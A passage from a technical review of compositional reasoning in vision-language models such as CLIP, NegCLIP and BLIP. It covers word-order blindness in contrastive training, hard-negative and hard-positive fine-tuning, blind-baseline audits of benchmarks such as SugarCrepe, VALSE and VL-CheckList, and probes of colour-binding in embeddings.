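| X-VLM | 79.1 | 63.3 | 46.3 | 96.7 | 86.9 | 85.5 |
| FLAVA | 45.4 | 33.8 | 18.2 | 70.7 | 50.4 | 40.4 |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the losses marginal, which is a fair description of BLIP's results on Flickr30k but less so of CLIP's on COCO. BLIP still found a correct caption 90% of the time after all the words had been shuffled, while CLIP lost about a third of its score. CLIP lost less under milder shuffles. Its COCO score was 42.0 when only the nouns and adjectives changed places, even though this shuffle most directly attaches properties to the wrong objects.

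Shuffling also produces text and images unlike anything in the training data, which probably causes some of the drop, so the loss of word order may account for less of it than the table suggests. With 25,000 COCO captions to choose from, five of them correct, random guessing would succeed 0.02% of the time, while CLIP still succeeded 34.1% of the time with scrambled captions. A good retrieval score is therefore weak evidence that a model can use word order.

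### Why the loss doesn't reward word order

Contrastive training is itself a retrieval task, carried out within each batch, so the same reasoning applies to it. Take a batch of four photos with the captions "the horse is eating the grass", "a red bus at a stop", "two boats on a lake" and "a child with a kite". Imagine a scorer that ignores word order. It gives a photo and a caption a similarity of 0.6 if the photo shows everything the caption names, and 0.1 if it shows none of it. With $t=10$ in the contrastive loss, the right caption for each photo gets a probability of

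$$\frac{e^{6}}{e^{6}+3e^{1}}=\frac{403.4}{411.6}\approx 0.98$$

and the loss term is 0.02. The numbers are the same when each caption has to find its photo, so the loss for the whole batch is also 0.02. A scorer that knew who was eating what could give exactly the same similarities, because no other caption in the batch mentions a horse or grass. Learning this would bring it no advantage.

Now add a swapped version of each caption to the batch, such as "the grass is eating the horse". The scorer gives this 0.6 as well, since it names the same things. Each photo now faces its own caption, the swapped version of that caption, and six captions about other things:

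$$\frac{e^{6}}{2e^{6}+6e^{1}}=\frac{403.4}{823.2}\approx 0.49$$

The loss term jumps to 0.71. The scorer can't get it below $\log 2$, or about 0.69, however it changes its similarities, because it always gives the right caption and the swapped one the same similarity. A scorer that used word order to give the swapped caption a similarity of only 0.3 would give the right caption a probability of 0.92 and have a loss term of 0.09, so using word order now lowers the loss.

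In ordinary training, two captions with the same words in a different order appear in the same batch only by chance. If a CLIP batch of 32,768 image-caption pairs happened to contain two such captions, a model that ignores word order would score them equally, which would add about 0.00004 to its loss.

### Planted shortcuts

The example shows that a model doesn't need word order to get a low loss, but not whether training actually leaves out information the model doesn't need. Bleeker and colleagues tested this by adding a shortcut to COCO and Flickr30k. They gave each photo a number, pasted it onto the photo as handwritten digits and added the same digits to the end of its captions. The rest of each photo and caption was unchanged, so a model could still learn everything it normally would, but it could also match the pairs using the digits alone.

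They trained two dual encoders this way. One was CLIP, which they fine-tuned (trained further from its existing state), and the other was VSE++, a small model that they trained from scratch. With the digits present at test time, both models matched photos and captions perfectly. Without the digits, Recall@1 for finding a caption looked like this:

| | Trained without digits | Trained with digits |
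|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 86.9 | 57.2 |
| CLIP, COCO | 63.8 | 13.6 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 52.6 | 0.1 |
| VSE++, COCO | 42.2 | 0.0 |

VSE++ had learned to read digits and almost nothing else. CLIP performed worse than before the fine-tuning, so the training had suppressed some of what it had learned earlier. Bleeker and colleagues also tried putting digits on only the photos or only the captions, where they are useless for matching. This barely changed the results, so the presence of digits alone did not cause the poor performance. The models relied more on the digits when there were more distinct numbers, which meant that fewer pairs in a batch shared the same one.

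They then tried two remedies from earlier research. Latent target decoding adds a second task, in which the model uses its own caption embedding to reconstruct a separate language model's representation of the caption. Implicit feature modification disturbs the features the model is currently using to tell pairs apart, so that it has to find others. On Flickr30k, latent target decoding raised VSE++ from 0.1 to 24.7 and CLIP from 57.2 to 64.0. In a separate set of runs, implicit feature modification raised CLIP from 57.9 to 73.8 but did not improve VSE++. All of these scores remained below those from training without digits.

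The experiment shows that a contrastive model can ignore nearly everything else in an image and its caption when an easy cue is enough to match them. But a unique number on every photo is a much easier and more reliable cue than anything in normal data, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how much ordinary CLIP training leaves out.

### NegCLIP

The obvious remedy is to put swapped captions into the training batches, so that matching words is no longer enough. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did this with the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP and called the result NegCLIP. They fine-tuned it on COCO as follows:

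1. For each caption, software swaps two nouns, adjectives, adverbs, verb phrases or noun phrases. "The horse is eating the grass and the zebra is drinking the water" becomes, for instance, a caption in which the zebra eats and the horse drinks. This gives up to five wrong captions per true one, and training uses one of them at a time.
2. CLIP compares all the photos with each other and finds the three most similar ones for each photo. One of these joins the batch, together with its true caption and a swapped one, so that the batch also contains photos that are hard to tell apart.
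3. Each photo has to pick its own caption from all the true and swapped captions in the batch. Each true caption has to pick its photo as before. The swapped captions don't take part in this second task, because no photo belongs to them.

For photo $i$, the loss term in step 3 is

$$-\log\frac{e^{t s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t s_{ij}}+\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t s_{ij}^{-}}}$$

where $s_{ij}^{-}$ is the similarity of photo $i$ and the swapped version of caption $j$. The only change from the ordinary loss is the second sum, which is what pushed the loss up in the example with the horse. The training took five passes through the data on a single graphics card, with batches of 1,024.

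To separate the effect of the hard negatives from that of extra training on COCO, Yuksekgonul and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP without them.

| | CLIP | Fine-tuned without hard negatives | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 59 | 63 | 81 |
| Attributes | 62 | 65 | 71 |
| COCO Order | 46 | 36 | 86 |
| Flickr30k Order | 59 | 50 | 91 |
| COCO, caption for a photo (Recall@1) | 50 | 59 | 56 |
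| ImageNet classification | 75 | 74 | 72 |

NegCLIP improved on all four tests but lost three points on ImageNet, a standard test of naming the object in a photo. Ordinary fine-tuning (middle column) made CLIP better at retrieval but worse at picking the correctly ordered caption, as we would expect if the ordinary loss doesn't reward word order.

The largest gains are on the order tests, whose scrambled captions resemble the swapped captions in the training data. On relations, NegCLIP improved mostly on verbs and on words like "on" and "in". It stayed at 50% on left and right, rose from 54% to 75% on "in front of", and fell from 56% to 29% on "behind". This may be because NegCLIP gives a higher score to whichever caption mentions the nearer object first, regardless of the relation. That bias would produce right answers for "in front of" and wrong ones for "behind", and would not help with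 left and right. CLIP fine-tuned without hard negatives shows the same pattern, with 70% on "in front of" and 34% on "behind", so the bias may come from how people write COCO captions.

### Hard positives

Every edited caption in NegCLIP's training data is wrong, so a model trained this way could learn to reject any caption that looks edited without learning which edits change the meaning. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* using hard positives, reworded captions that keep the original meaning and should still match the image.

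They made 28,748 hard positives by swapping the order of the two objects in ARO's attribution captions while keeping each property with its object, as in "the open door and the crouched cat". They made another 27,443 by replacing a word or phrase. For "cutting board next to pan", the hard negative is "cutting board far from pan" and the hard positive is "cutting board near pan". A model passes a case only if both correct captions score higher than the wrong one. Random scoring would pass 1/3 of cases, because each of the three captions is equally likely to score lowest.

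The table shows how some of the models scored on the replaced words. SVLC and DAC are other ways of training CLIP on hard negatives, and DAC-LLM also uses detailed captions written by a language model. The third and fifth columns give the scores rescaled as in the GroupMatch table for Winoground.

| | Hard negative only | From chance to perfect | With hard positive | From chance to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
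| CLIP | 61.6 | 23% | 46.8 | 20% |
| NegCLIP | 68.6 | 37% | 52.1 | 28% |
| SVLC | 76.6 | 53% | 44.5 | 17% |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 75% | 48.9 | 23% |

Adding the hard positives lowers DAC-LLM's score by 38.7 points and removes nearly all of its advantage over CLIP. SVLC ends up below CLIP. Kamath and colleagues conclude that earlier work had greatly overstated the benefits of hard negatives, and they are right about these two methods. The case against NegCLIP is weaker. Its score falls by 16.6 points, but the score expected from chance also falls by 16.7, and NegCLIP still beats CLIP. It also stays ahead on the reordered captions, scoring 56.7 to CLIP's 49.6.

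A few of the rewordings aren't exact equivalents. For example, "above" becomes "on top of", but a cloud above a hill isn't on top of it. Still, the two people who judged a sample of 100 cases agreed on the right ranking for 97, so flawed rewordings explain only a small part of the models' failures.

The similarity scores support the idea that the models learned a new shortcut, which is to detect edited captions. For a photo of brown grass, CLIP gave "brown grass" 0.236, "blue grass" 0.240 and "chestnut grass" 0.249. A model trained on hard negatives gave them 0.152, 0.143 and 0.134. It correctly scored "blue grass" below "brown grass", but it scored the harmless synonym lower still. DAC-LLM showed the same pattern on average over all the replaced words, with 0.160 for the original captions, 0.134 for the wrong ones and 0.131 for the correct rewordings. A radiology model with this shortcut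 might accept "no pneumothorax" and reject "pneumothorax is absent".

Kamath and colleagues propose training on both hard positives and hard negatives. They had a language model, Llama 2, write one hard positive for each of COCO's 591,753 training captions, and they added one hard negative for each. On the replaced-word test with hard positives included, CLIP fine-tuned on both scored 58.0, compared with 55.7 after training on the same hard negatives alone. On the rescaled measure, including hard positives in the test lowered its score only from 38% to 37%. On reordered captions, the gain from training on both was tiny, from 60.5 to 61.1.

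The benefit also didn't transfer well between types of edit. A model trained only on reordered captions scored 51.6 on captions with replaced words, and one trained only on replaced words scored 55.6 on reordered captions. Training on hard positives alone didn't work either, presumably because the model learned to ignore all edits.

### SugarCrepe++ and later training methods

Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024), in *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset*, built a similar test with freer rewordings. It has 4,757 photos from COCO, each with two correct captions and a wrong one. For one photo, the correct captions are "A tractor and two boats beside the water" and "Couple of boats and a tractor located next to the water", and the wrong one has the tractor and boats far from the water. A language model wrote the second correct caption, and two people checked and corrected the results. The pass rule and chance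 level are the same as in Kamath and colleagues' test.

In *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Peleg, Singh and Hein (2025) compared several training methods, including their own, CLIC, on SugarCrepe++ and Winoground.

| | SugarCrepe++, replaced words | SugarCrepe++, swapped words | Winoground Text | Winoground Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 69.5 | 45.7 | 31.2 | 8.7 |
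| NegCLIP | 70.5 | 56.4 | 30.2 | 8.0 |
| DAC-LLM | 53.7 | 32.2 | 22.5 | 4.7 |
| CLIC (best version) | 76.0 | 61.5 | 32.2 | 10.7 |
| Chance | 33.3 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 16.7 |

The pattern from the hard positives repeats here. DAC-LLM falls well below plain CLIP and is at chance on swapped words, while NegCLIP keeps a clear gain on them. But NegCLIP may have an advantage because it was trained on COCO, and the test photos also come from COCO.

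CLIC makes its training examples by putting two unrelated photos side by side and joining their captions. It makes the wrong caption by swapping a word from one photo's caption with a word of the same type from the other's. Each double photo also gets four correct captions, one of which reverses the order of the two sentences, so training includes changes that keep the meaning as well as changes that alter it. Peleg and colleagues fine-tuned only the text encoder. Unlike the earlier methods they compared, CLIC improved both SugarCrepe++ scores and ordinary retrieval.

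SugarCrepe++ also has a text-only version, in which the two correct captions must be more similar to each other than either is to the wrong one. CLIP passed 25.9% of the swapped cases, below the chance level of a third, so its text encoder often puts captions with the same words closer together than captions with the same meaning. Dumpala and colleagues see the text encoder as the main bottleneck for this reason. But the version of CLIC that did best with photos scored 23.1% without them, lower than CLIP. A model can evidently get better at matching captions to photos without getting better at the text-only test.

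Later work has continued to train on rewordings. *Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions* (2025) introduces READ, which trains the text encoder to give a caption and a machine-written paraphrase similar embeddings. One paraphrase per caption was about as good as five, and replacing 10% to 20% of the paraphrases with unrelated captions lowered the scores by only 1.2% to 2.0% on average. The paraphrases therefore take little effort to produce, since they needn't be numerous or perfect.

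These methods are still additions to ordinary contrastive training, and the standard CLIP and SigLIP models, which Anudeep and Poddar were still testing in 2026, were trained without them. The gains also haven't carried over to Winoground's handwritten captions. NegCLIP's Text Score there is one point lower than CLIP's, and even CLIC gets only four more of the 400 groups right than CLIP.

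## SugarCrepe and the models that pass without seeing the image

NegCLIP's large gains on ARO may be due in large part to the wording of ARO's wrong captions. *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the correct caption is "The boy is playing in the park" and the wrong one is "The park is playing in the boy". A person can reject the second caption without seeing the photo, and so can a model that only estimates how likely a sentence is, so a benchmark made of such captions contains a shortcut of its own.

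Researchers look for these shortcuts with a blind baseline, a model or rule that answers the test questions without access to the image. If a blind baseline scores well above chance, a model given the image could have got the same score from the text alone.

### Captions that are wrong for any picture

*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined ARO and two similar benchmarks, CREPE and VL-CheckList. CREPE makes wrong captions by replacing words, swapping them or adding "no" or "not". VL-CheckList replaces an object, a property or a relation. In all three, software changes the captions by fixed rules, which produces captions such as "Olives and grape inside a plate", "Empty zebras" and "There is a words".

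The SugarCrepe paper tested two blind baselines, which don't see the image. One was Vera, a model that rates how plausible a statement is, and the other was a grammar checker. Each picked the caption it rated higher. On nine of ten tasks, at least one of them beat the best of 17 CLIP models.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, tried stronger blind baselines on ARO. These included OPT, an ordinary language model, and BLIP, which can write captions as well as match them to images. They gave BLIP random noise instead of the photo and computed how likely it was to write each caption.

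| | Relations | Attributes | COCO Order | Flickr30k Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 59.0 | 62.0 | 46.0 | 60.0 |
| NegCLIP | 81.0 | 71.0 | 86.0 | 91.0 |
| OPT, no image | 84.7 | 79.8 | 97.9 | 98.6 |
| BLIP, noise image | 87.6 | 80.7 | 98.6 | 99.1 |
| Chance | 50.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

Both blind models beat NegCLIP on all four tests, so NegCLIP's 22-point gain on relations could come entirely from learning which captions sound odd, although the table doesn't show that it did.

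### How SugarCrepe's builders tried to remove the cues

SugarCrepe has 7,512 examples, each with a COCO photo, its correct caption and one wrong caption, so chance is 50%. Hsieh and colleagues built it in three stages:

1. ChatGPT rewrote the correct caption into a wrong one, with instructions to keep it fluent and sensible. It replaced an object, property or relation, swapped two objects or two properties, or added an object or property. For "Man swinging tennis racket while group of people watches", the older rules gave "Group swinging tennis racket while man of people watches". ChatGPT had the group swing the racket while the man watched.
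2. People checked the wrong captions against the photos and removed any that happened to be true.
3. Hsieh and colleagues balanced the remaining examples using Vera and the grammar checker. Suppose the correct caption leads by a certain amount on both ratings in 300 examples, and the wrong caption leads by the same amounts in 120. They would keep 120 of each (the numbers are invented).

After the third stage, Vera and the grammar checker scored between 49% and 50% on every type of example. The balancing guarantees these scores, so they don't show whether other cues remain.

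They left out negation because only the wrong captions in CREPE's negation test contain an added "no" or "not", and a model can learn to reject those words. Their own training experiment shows how easily this happens. They fine-tuned CLIP on one kind of rule-made wrong caption at a time, then tested it on rule-made captions and on SugarCrepe:

| Wrong captions in training | Rule-made: replaced | Rule-made: swapped | Rule-made: negated | SugarCrepe: replaced | SugarCrepe: swapped | SugarCrepe: added |
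|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 68.8 | 61.2 | 84.8 | 70.8 | 85.6 |
| Replaced | 94.5 | 90.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 | 74.9 | 90.2 |
| Swapped | 82.9 | 94.5 | 77.6 | 85.5 | 76.2 | 86.6 |
| Negated | 77.2 | 68.9 | 99.5 | 85.0 | 70.3 | 85.8 |
| (People) | 95.3 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 99.5 | 99.0 |

Training on negated captions raised the score on them from 61.2 to 99.5, slightly above the human score, and barely changed the other scores in the table. A model that had learned to reject every caption containing "no" or "not" would produce the same pattern. On chest X-rays, a model using this rule would reject every correct statement that a finding is absent.

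Training on swapped captions raised the score by 26 points on rule-made swaps but only 5 on SugarCrepe's. Most of the gain was therefore specific to rule-made captions, and Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the older tests hugely overestimated how well such methods work. The smaller gain doesn't prove that the models learned only to spot odd captions, since the swaps ChatGPT wrote for SugarCrepe also differ from the training examples in other ways.

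### Blind models on SugarCrepe

Udandarao and colleagues surveyed 17 benchmarks and give detailed blind scores for three of them, including SugarCrepe. Their simplest baseline uses the language model LLaMA2-13B to compute how likely each caption is. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a caption $C$ with tokens $c_1,\dots,c_n$, the total log-likelihood and the average per token are

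$$L_{\text{unnorm}}(C)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log P(c_k\mid c_1,\dots,c_{k-1}),\qquad L_{\text{norm}}(C)=\frac{1}{n}L_{\text{unnorm}}(C)$$

where $P(c_k\mid c_1,\dots,c_{k-1})$ is the probability of a token given the ones before it. The baseline picks the caption with the higher value.

The two versions can rank captions differently because each extra token usually lowers the total. One SugarCrepe example has the correct caption "A teddy bear next to a stuffed fish" and the wrong caption "A teddy bear and a stuffed fish and a robot toy". Suppose each word is one token, and the averages are −3.0 for the correct caption and −2.8 for the wrong one. The totals are then −24.0 and −30.8. The correct caption has the higher total, mainly because it is shorter, but the wrong one has the higher average.

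Udandarao and colleagues also trained two captioning models of their own, called BlindCap, on a large web dataset, one on images and captions and the other on captions alone. They then fine-tuned a copy of each on COCO captions. They tested all four models without images, and each model picked the caption with the higher average log-likelihood. The last column below shows the best of the four, the COCO-tuned copy of the model trained on images and captions.

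| | CLIP | LLaMA, average | LLaMA, total | Best BlindCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object added | 77.2 | 16.3 | 92.0 | 97.8 |
| Property added | 68.2 | 51.6 | 93.6 | 99.3 |
| Object replaced | 90.9 | 43.2 | 46.3 | 71.6 |
| Property replaced | 80.0 | 55.3 | 59.0 | 74.0 |
| Relation replaced | 69.2 | 63.6 | 67.4 | 81.6 |
| Objects swapped | 61.4 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 74.4 |
| Properties swapped | 64.0 | 71.5 | 69.5 | 78.4 |
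| Average | 72.9 | 52.5 | 70.9 | 82.4 |

The best blind model beats CLIP by 9.5 points on average. Much of this lead comes from the two types with added words, where length is a strong cue. Without those two types, BlindCap would average 76.0 and CLIP 73.1. LLaMA's 16.3 on added objects also reveals a cue, because choosing the caption with the *lower* average would score 83.7.

Before the COCO fine-tuning, the two BlindCap versions averaged 79.0 and 78.8, so training with images made almost no difference. The fine-tuning added about 3.5 points to each. SugarCrepe's correct captions are human-written COCO captions and its wrong ones are ChatGPT's edits of them, so familiarity with COCO's style helps a model pick the correct one.

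Balancing had removed the cues that Vera and the grammar checker could measure but left cues that other models could use. In the audit, the grammar checker averaged 52.7 on SugarCrepe. Two other models from the same family averaged 67.8 and 68.5, and a larger language model, Flan-T5-XL, reached 79.5. Hsieh and colleagues had acknowledged that their two measures might miss some cues.

### VALSE and VL-CheckList

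The other two benchmarks with detailed blind scores are VL-CheckList and VALSE. *VALSE* (Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues, 2021) covers existence, plurality, counting, spatial relations, actions and coreference (what a word like "she" refers to). Each example has an image, a correct caption and a wrong one that differs in a word or phrase.

They took blind models into account from the start. They kept word frequencies similar in correct and wrong captions, and for relations and actions they used language models to suggest plausible replacements. They included an example only if at least two of three human judges accepted the correct caption and rejected the wrong one.

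Their existence test also handles negation more carefully than CREPE does. It contrasts captions such as "There are no animals shown" and "There are animals shown", and the version with "no" is correct in half of the 505 examples. A model that rejected every caption with "no" would therefore score about 50%. The language models GPT-1 and GPT-2 scored 61.8% and 58.0% without images, and CLIP scored 66.9%. ViLBERT 12-in-1, which processes image and text together, scored 95.6%, so the test was not too hard for models of that period.

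Relations and actions were harder to protect from models that never see the image. GPT-1 scored 77.2 on relations, and GPT-2 scored 76.9 when the participants in an action were swapped. Such swaps produce captions like "A ball throws a tennis player", and Parcalabescu and colleagues warned that models might solve these parts of the benchmark first.

In the later audit, LLaMA's average log-likelihood scored 65.4 on VALSE, against 64.0 for CLIP. The other five blind baselines scored between 60.3 and 63.8. LLaMA's narrow win reflects CLIP's weakness as much as VALSE's cues. Blind models did well on relations and swapped actions but stayed near chance on ordinary counting.

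The gap is larger on VL-CheckList, where the best blind model averaged 79.2 and CLIP averaged 71.6. The blind model scored 87.8 on relations, 24 points above CLIP, but 72.8 on objects, ten points below CLIP.

### Does CLIP use the same cues?

A blind model that passes shows that the test can be passed without the image, but not how CLIP gets its score. On SugarCrepe, CLIP scores 90.9 on replaced objects while the best blind model gets 71.6, so CLIP must be using the photos there. On added objects, CLIP gets only 77.2, although a blind model can get 97.8. CLIP evidently isn't fully using the cues that BlindCap uses, though it may use some of them.

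The cues don't explain CLIP's low score on swapped objects, since they could do so only if they favoured the wrong caption. CLIP had the photo and the caption but scored 13 points below a model with only the caption. People score 99% on this type, so faulty examples aren't the reason. The audit therefore doesn't undermine the finding that CLIP is weak on swaps, but it makes NegCLIP's high scores on ARO much weaker evidence of compositional understanding.

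For generative models, Lin and colleagues tested the influence of caption likelihood more directly. They first scored each caption $\mathbf{t}$ by the probability that BLIP would write it for image $\mathbf{i}$. They then divided by an estimate of how likely BLIP was to write it without a real image:

$$\frac{P(\mathbf{t}\mid\mathbf{i})}{P(\mathbf{t})^{\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha=0$, the score favours captions that are common regardless of the image, and $\alpha=1$ divides this preference out. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 lowered BLIP's accuracy from 99.5 to 44.5 on Flickr30k Order, but only from 95.3 to 87.9 on ARO's attribution test.

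The first drop probably exaggerates how little BLIP used the image, because dividing by a very small probability raises the scores of rare texts too much, and scrambled captions are extremely rare. Still, BLIP's near-perfect score on scrambled captions clearly depended on what it had learned about ordinary captions. BLIP did best on SugarCrepe's three groups with a value of $\alpha$ chosen for each group, scoring 95.1 on replaced words, 92.4 on swapped words and 97.4 on added words. These scores are well above the 70.9 to 77.1 it achieved with noise images.

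*When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) uses a similar comparison to study language bias. The model fills in a missing word in a sentence, once with the image and once without it.

### Advice for building better tests

Udandarao and colleagues make four recommendations:

- Correct and wrong captions should come from the same kind of source, for example all from people or all from one language model.
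- Each image should have several correct or wrong captions.
- Models should match several images and captions in both directions, as in Winoground's Group Score.
- Builders should curate examples by hand instead of relying on one model to filter out the cues.

Adding more wrong captions doesn't by itself stop a model from passing without the image. ARO's order tests have four wrong captions per photo, and blind BLIP still gets 99% on them because all four sound wrong. Testing matches in both directions, from image to caption and from caption to image, is a stronger protection. As Lin and colleagues explain, a model that relies on caption likelihood picks the same caption for both images in a Winoground group, so it gets one image wrong and fails the group.

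The older tests have stayed in use. *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens* (October 2025) still used ARO and VALSE.

A newer benchmark, COMPASS, follows part of the advice. Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*, used GPT-4o mini to write the correct captions from Visual Genome's labels and to suggest replacement words for the wrong ones. In their tests of objects, properties and relations, each correct caption has four wrong versions. The words that distinguish correct captions from wrong ones still come from somewhat different sources, because people chose the original labels and GPT-4o mini chose the replacements. COMPASS has no group score, and Gandhi and colleagues considered it too large for people to validate.

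They checked for cues using GPT-2's perplexity, $e^{-L_{\text{norm}}}$, which is lower for more likely text. For each correct caption, they took the wrong caption with the closest perplexity and compared the two sets. On a scale where 0 means no difference, the gap was below 0.1 for objects and properties and about 0.26 for relations.

This is less reassuring than a blind baseline would be, because the measure compares the sets as a whole, not each correct caption with its own wrong versions. If captions varied widely in likelihood but every correct caption were slightly likelier than its own wrong versions, the measure could be close to 0 even though a blind model got every example right. The check also relies on a single language model, and SugarCrepe had already shown that one model can fail to detect cues that another detects easily.

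## Colour-binding tests: what the embeddings contain and what the match score uses

Pictures of coloured shapes give a cleaner test than everyday photos because "red cube and blue sphere" is as plausible as "blue cube and red sphere", so a model that can't see the image can't tell which caption is right. Choosing correctly requires binding, which means linking each attribute to the right object. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, used such pictures to find out why CLIP fails at this. Either its embeddings don't encode which object has which colour, or they do, but the cosine similarity between image and text doesn't use that information.

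### Reading colours from the embeddings

Most of the paper's evidence comes from two sets of computer-generated pictures. CLEVR scenes show two of three shapes (cube, sphere and cylinder), each in one of eight colours. PUG:SPARE, which the paper introduces, shows two of twelve animals in different colours. An older version always had blue or grass-textured animals on the left and red or stone ones on the right, so a model could have inferred an animal's colour from its position.

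CLIP picked the right caption over the colour-swapped one in 56% of CLEVR cases and 50% of PUG:SPARE cases, where guessing would get 50%.

Koishigarina and colleagues then trained linear probes. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that takes a model's embedding as input, while the model itself stays unchanged. For the question "what colour is the cube?", the probe learns a vector $\mathbf{w}_c$ and a number $b_c$ for each colour $c$, and it answers with the colour that has the highest value of

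$$\mathbf{w}_c\cdot\mathbf{v}+b_c$$

where $\mathbf{v}$ is the embedding. If such a simple rule works on new scenes, the embedding must contain the answer in an accessible form. They trained separate probes for each object, and for images and texts. The test scenes showed combinations that were missing from the training scenes, so a probe might learn from a brown cube next to a blue sphere and face a brown cube next to a red cylinder in the test.

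| | CLEVR | PUG:SPARE |
|---|---|---|
| Right caption over swapped caption | 56 | 50 |
| Object's colour, from the image embedding | 96 | 95 |
| Object's colour, from the text embedding | 100 | 100 |

Koishigarina and colleagues compare the probe scores with random guessing among eight colours, which would be right 12.5% of the time. A fairer baseline is a probe on an embedding that records both colours but not which object has which. On CLEVR, that probe would be right half the time when the colours differ and always when they match, which happens in one of eight colour combinations. Its overall accuracy would be about 56%, still far below CLIP's 96%.

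As a bag-of-words control, they also trained new encoders from scratch to report which colours a scene or caption contains, without linking them to objects, and then trained probes on the embeddings. The probes scored 66% on images and 85% on texts. Both are above 56%, so the control encoders kept some binding that their task didn't require, and the text encoder kept a lot. CLIP's perfect score on text is therefore less remarkable than it looks. Its 96% on images, compared with the control's 66%, is stronger evidence that its training produced something useful.

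As scenes grew to ten objects, the probes' accuracy stayed above 80% on text but fell from about 90% to about 60% on images. In another test, a probe had to tell whether a picture full of green spheres and red cubes also contained one red sphere. It was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects, while CLIP stayed at chance when choosing between two captions. The probe could pass this test without binding information if the embedding contained exact counts, because the red sphere makes the red objects outnumber the cubes by one. But this seems unlikely, since CLIP would have to count dozens of objects exactly.

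### Lining up images and texts with a linear map

Both embeddings can contain the binding without the cosine similarity using it. Take made-up embeddings of only three numbers:

| | Red cube, blue sphere | Blue cube, red sphere |
|---|---|---|
| Image | (1, 0.3, 0) | (1, −0.3, 0) |
| Caption | (1, 0, 0.3) | (1, 0, −0.3) |

The first number in each embedding represents what the scenes share: a cube, a sphere, red and blue. The second number in the image embeddings encodes which colour belongs to which shape, as does the third number in the caption embeddings. A probe can read this binding from either embedding, but cosine similarity multiplies numbers in matching positions, so the binding is always multiplied by zero. Each image therefore has a similarity of 0.92 to both captions. If we swap the second and third numbers in the caption embeddings, the similarity becomes 1.00 for the right caption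 and 0.83 for the wrong one.

Something like this seems to happen in CLIP. Koishigarina and colleagues compared the vectors that the image probes and text probes had learned, and found a cosine similarity of only 0.20 on CLEVR and 0.09 on PUG:SPARE. They then learned a matrix $\mathbf{A}$ that changes the text embedding $\mathbf{u}$ before the comparison:

$$s=\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{A}\mathbf{u}$$

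This method, called LABCLIP, starts with the identity matrix, which leaves $\mathbf{u}$ unchanged, and trains it with the usual contrastive loss, using swapped captions as hard negatives. CLIP's encoders stay frozen. Accuracy in choosing the right caption rose from 58% to 95% on CLEVR (the baseline is 58% rather than 56% because this comparison comes from a separate set of results) and from 50% to 94% on PUG:SPARE. The similarity between the image and text probes also rose, to 0.75 on CLEVR and 0.65 on PUG:SPARE.

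They also trained the map on everyday photos, either from COCO or from CC3M, a collection of three million captioned web images.

| | CLIP | NegCLIP | Map trained on COCO | Map trained on CC3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO attributes | 63 | 71 | 69 | 68 |
| ARO relations | 63 | 81 | 82 | 78 |
| SugarCrepe, swapped words | 62 | 75 | 74 | 68 |
| ImageNet, using only class names | 56 | 53 | 46 | 51 |

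One matrix of about 262,000 numbers therefore does almost as well on these compositional tests as NegCLIP, for which Yuksekgonul and colleagues retrained all 151 million of CLIP's parameters. But these gains are weaker evidence of binding than the results on coloured shapes. CLIP's image embeddings point in broadly similar directions, so a map can raise or lower a caption's score for all photos at once, and could learn to give odd-sounding captions lower scores. Part of the SugarCrepe gain also comes from familiarity with COCO, since a map trained on COCO without any swapped captions scored 69, achieving more than half of the improvement. Neither explanation applies to the coloured shapes, because every swapped caption correctly describes another picture.

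The map also does poorly on colour-object pairs that are missing from its training data. Koishigarina and colleagues trained it on an earlier dataset whose training set left out some pairs, such as "brown cube". It scored 1.29% on those pairs, where a fully fine-tuned CLIP had scored 0.25%. After they reshuffled the data so that every pair occurred in training, the map scored 94.3%. It seems to have learned to match particular pairs between images and text rather than a general rule for attaching any colour to any object.

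### Does the text encoder lose the information?

Two years earlier, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) had reached a different conclusion in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*. They measured how much of a caption survives when a text encoder compresses it into one vector. They trained a language model, T5, to reconstruct web captions from their embeddings, then tested it on 18,100 short captions ranging from "a cat" to "an orange cat and a brown dog". A reconstruction counted as correct only if every word was right.

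The larger CLIP model tested, ViT-L/14, allowed perfect reconstruction of 28.5% of all captions and 23.6% of those with two coloured or otherwise described objects. NegCLIP, which is based on the smaller ViT-B/32, did better on the two-object captions, with 35.6% against 17.8% for ordinary ViT-B/32. An encoder trained specifically so that T5 could rebuild the sentence reached 92.9% overall, so the limit doesn't come from using a single vector in itself.

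To connect this with image matching, Kamath and colleagues collected 600 pairs of photos whose captions differ by one word, such as "a person before opening an umbrella" and "a person after opening an umbrella", and applied Winoground's Text and Image tests. Random scores would fail each test 75% of the time. When T5 had rebuilt at least one caption wrongly, ViT-L/14 failed the Text test 83% of the time and the Image test 96% of the time. When T5 had rebuilt both captions correctly, the failure rates were 47% and 59%. They conclude that a recoverable caption is necessary for good matching but not sufficient.

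The evidence for "necessary" is only a correlation. For instance, captions about left and right are hard both to rebuild and to match, but the difficulty in matching them could come from the image encoder.

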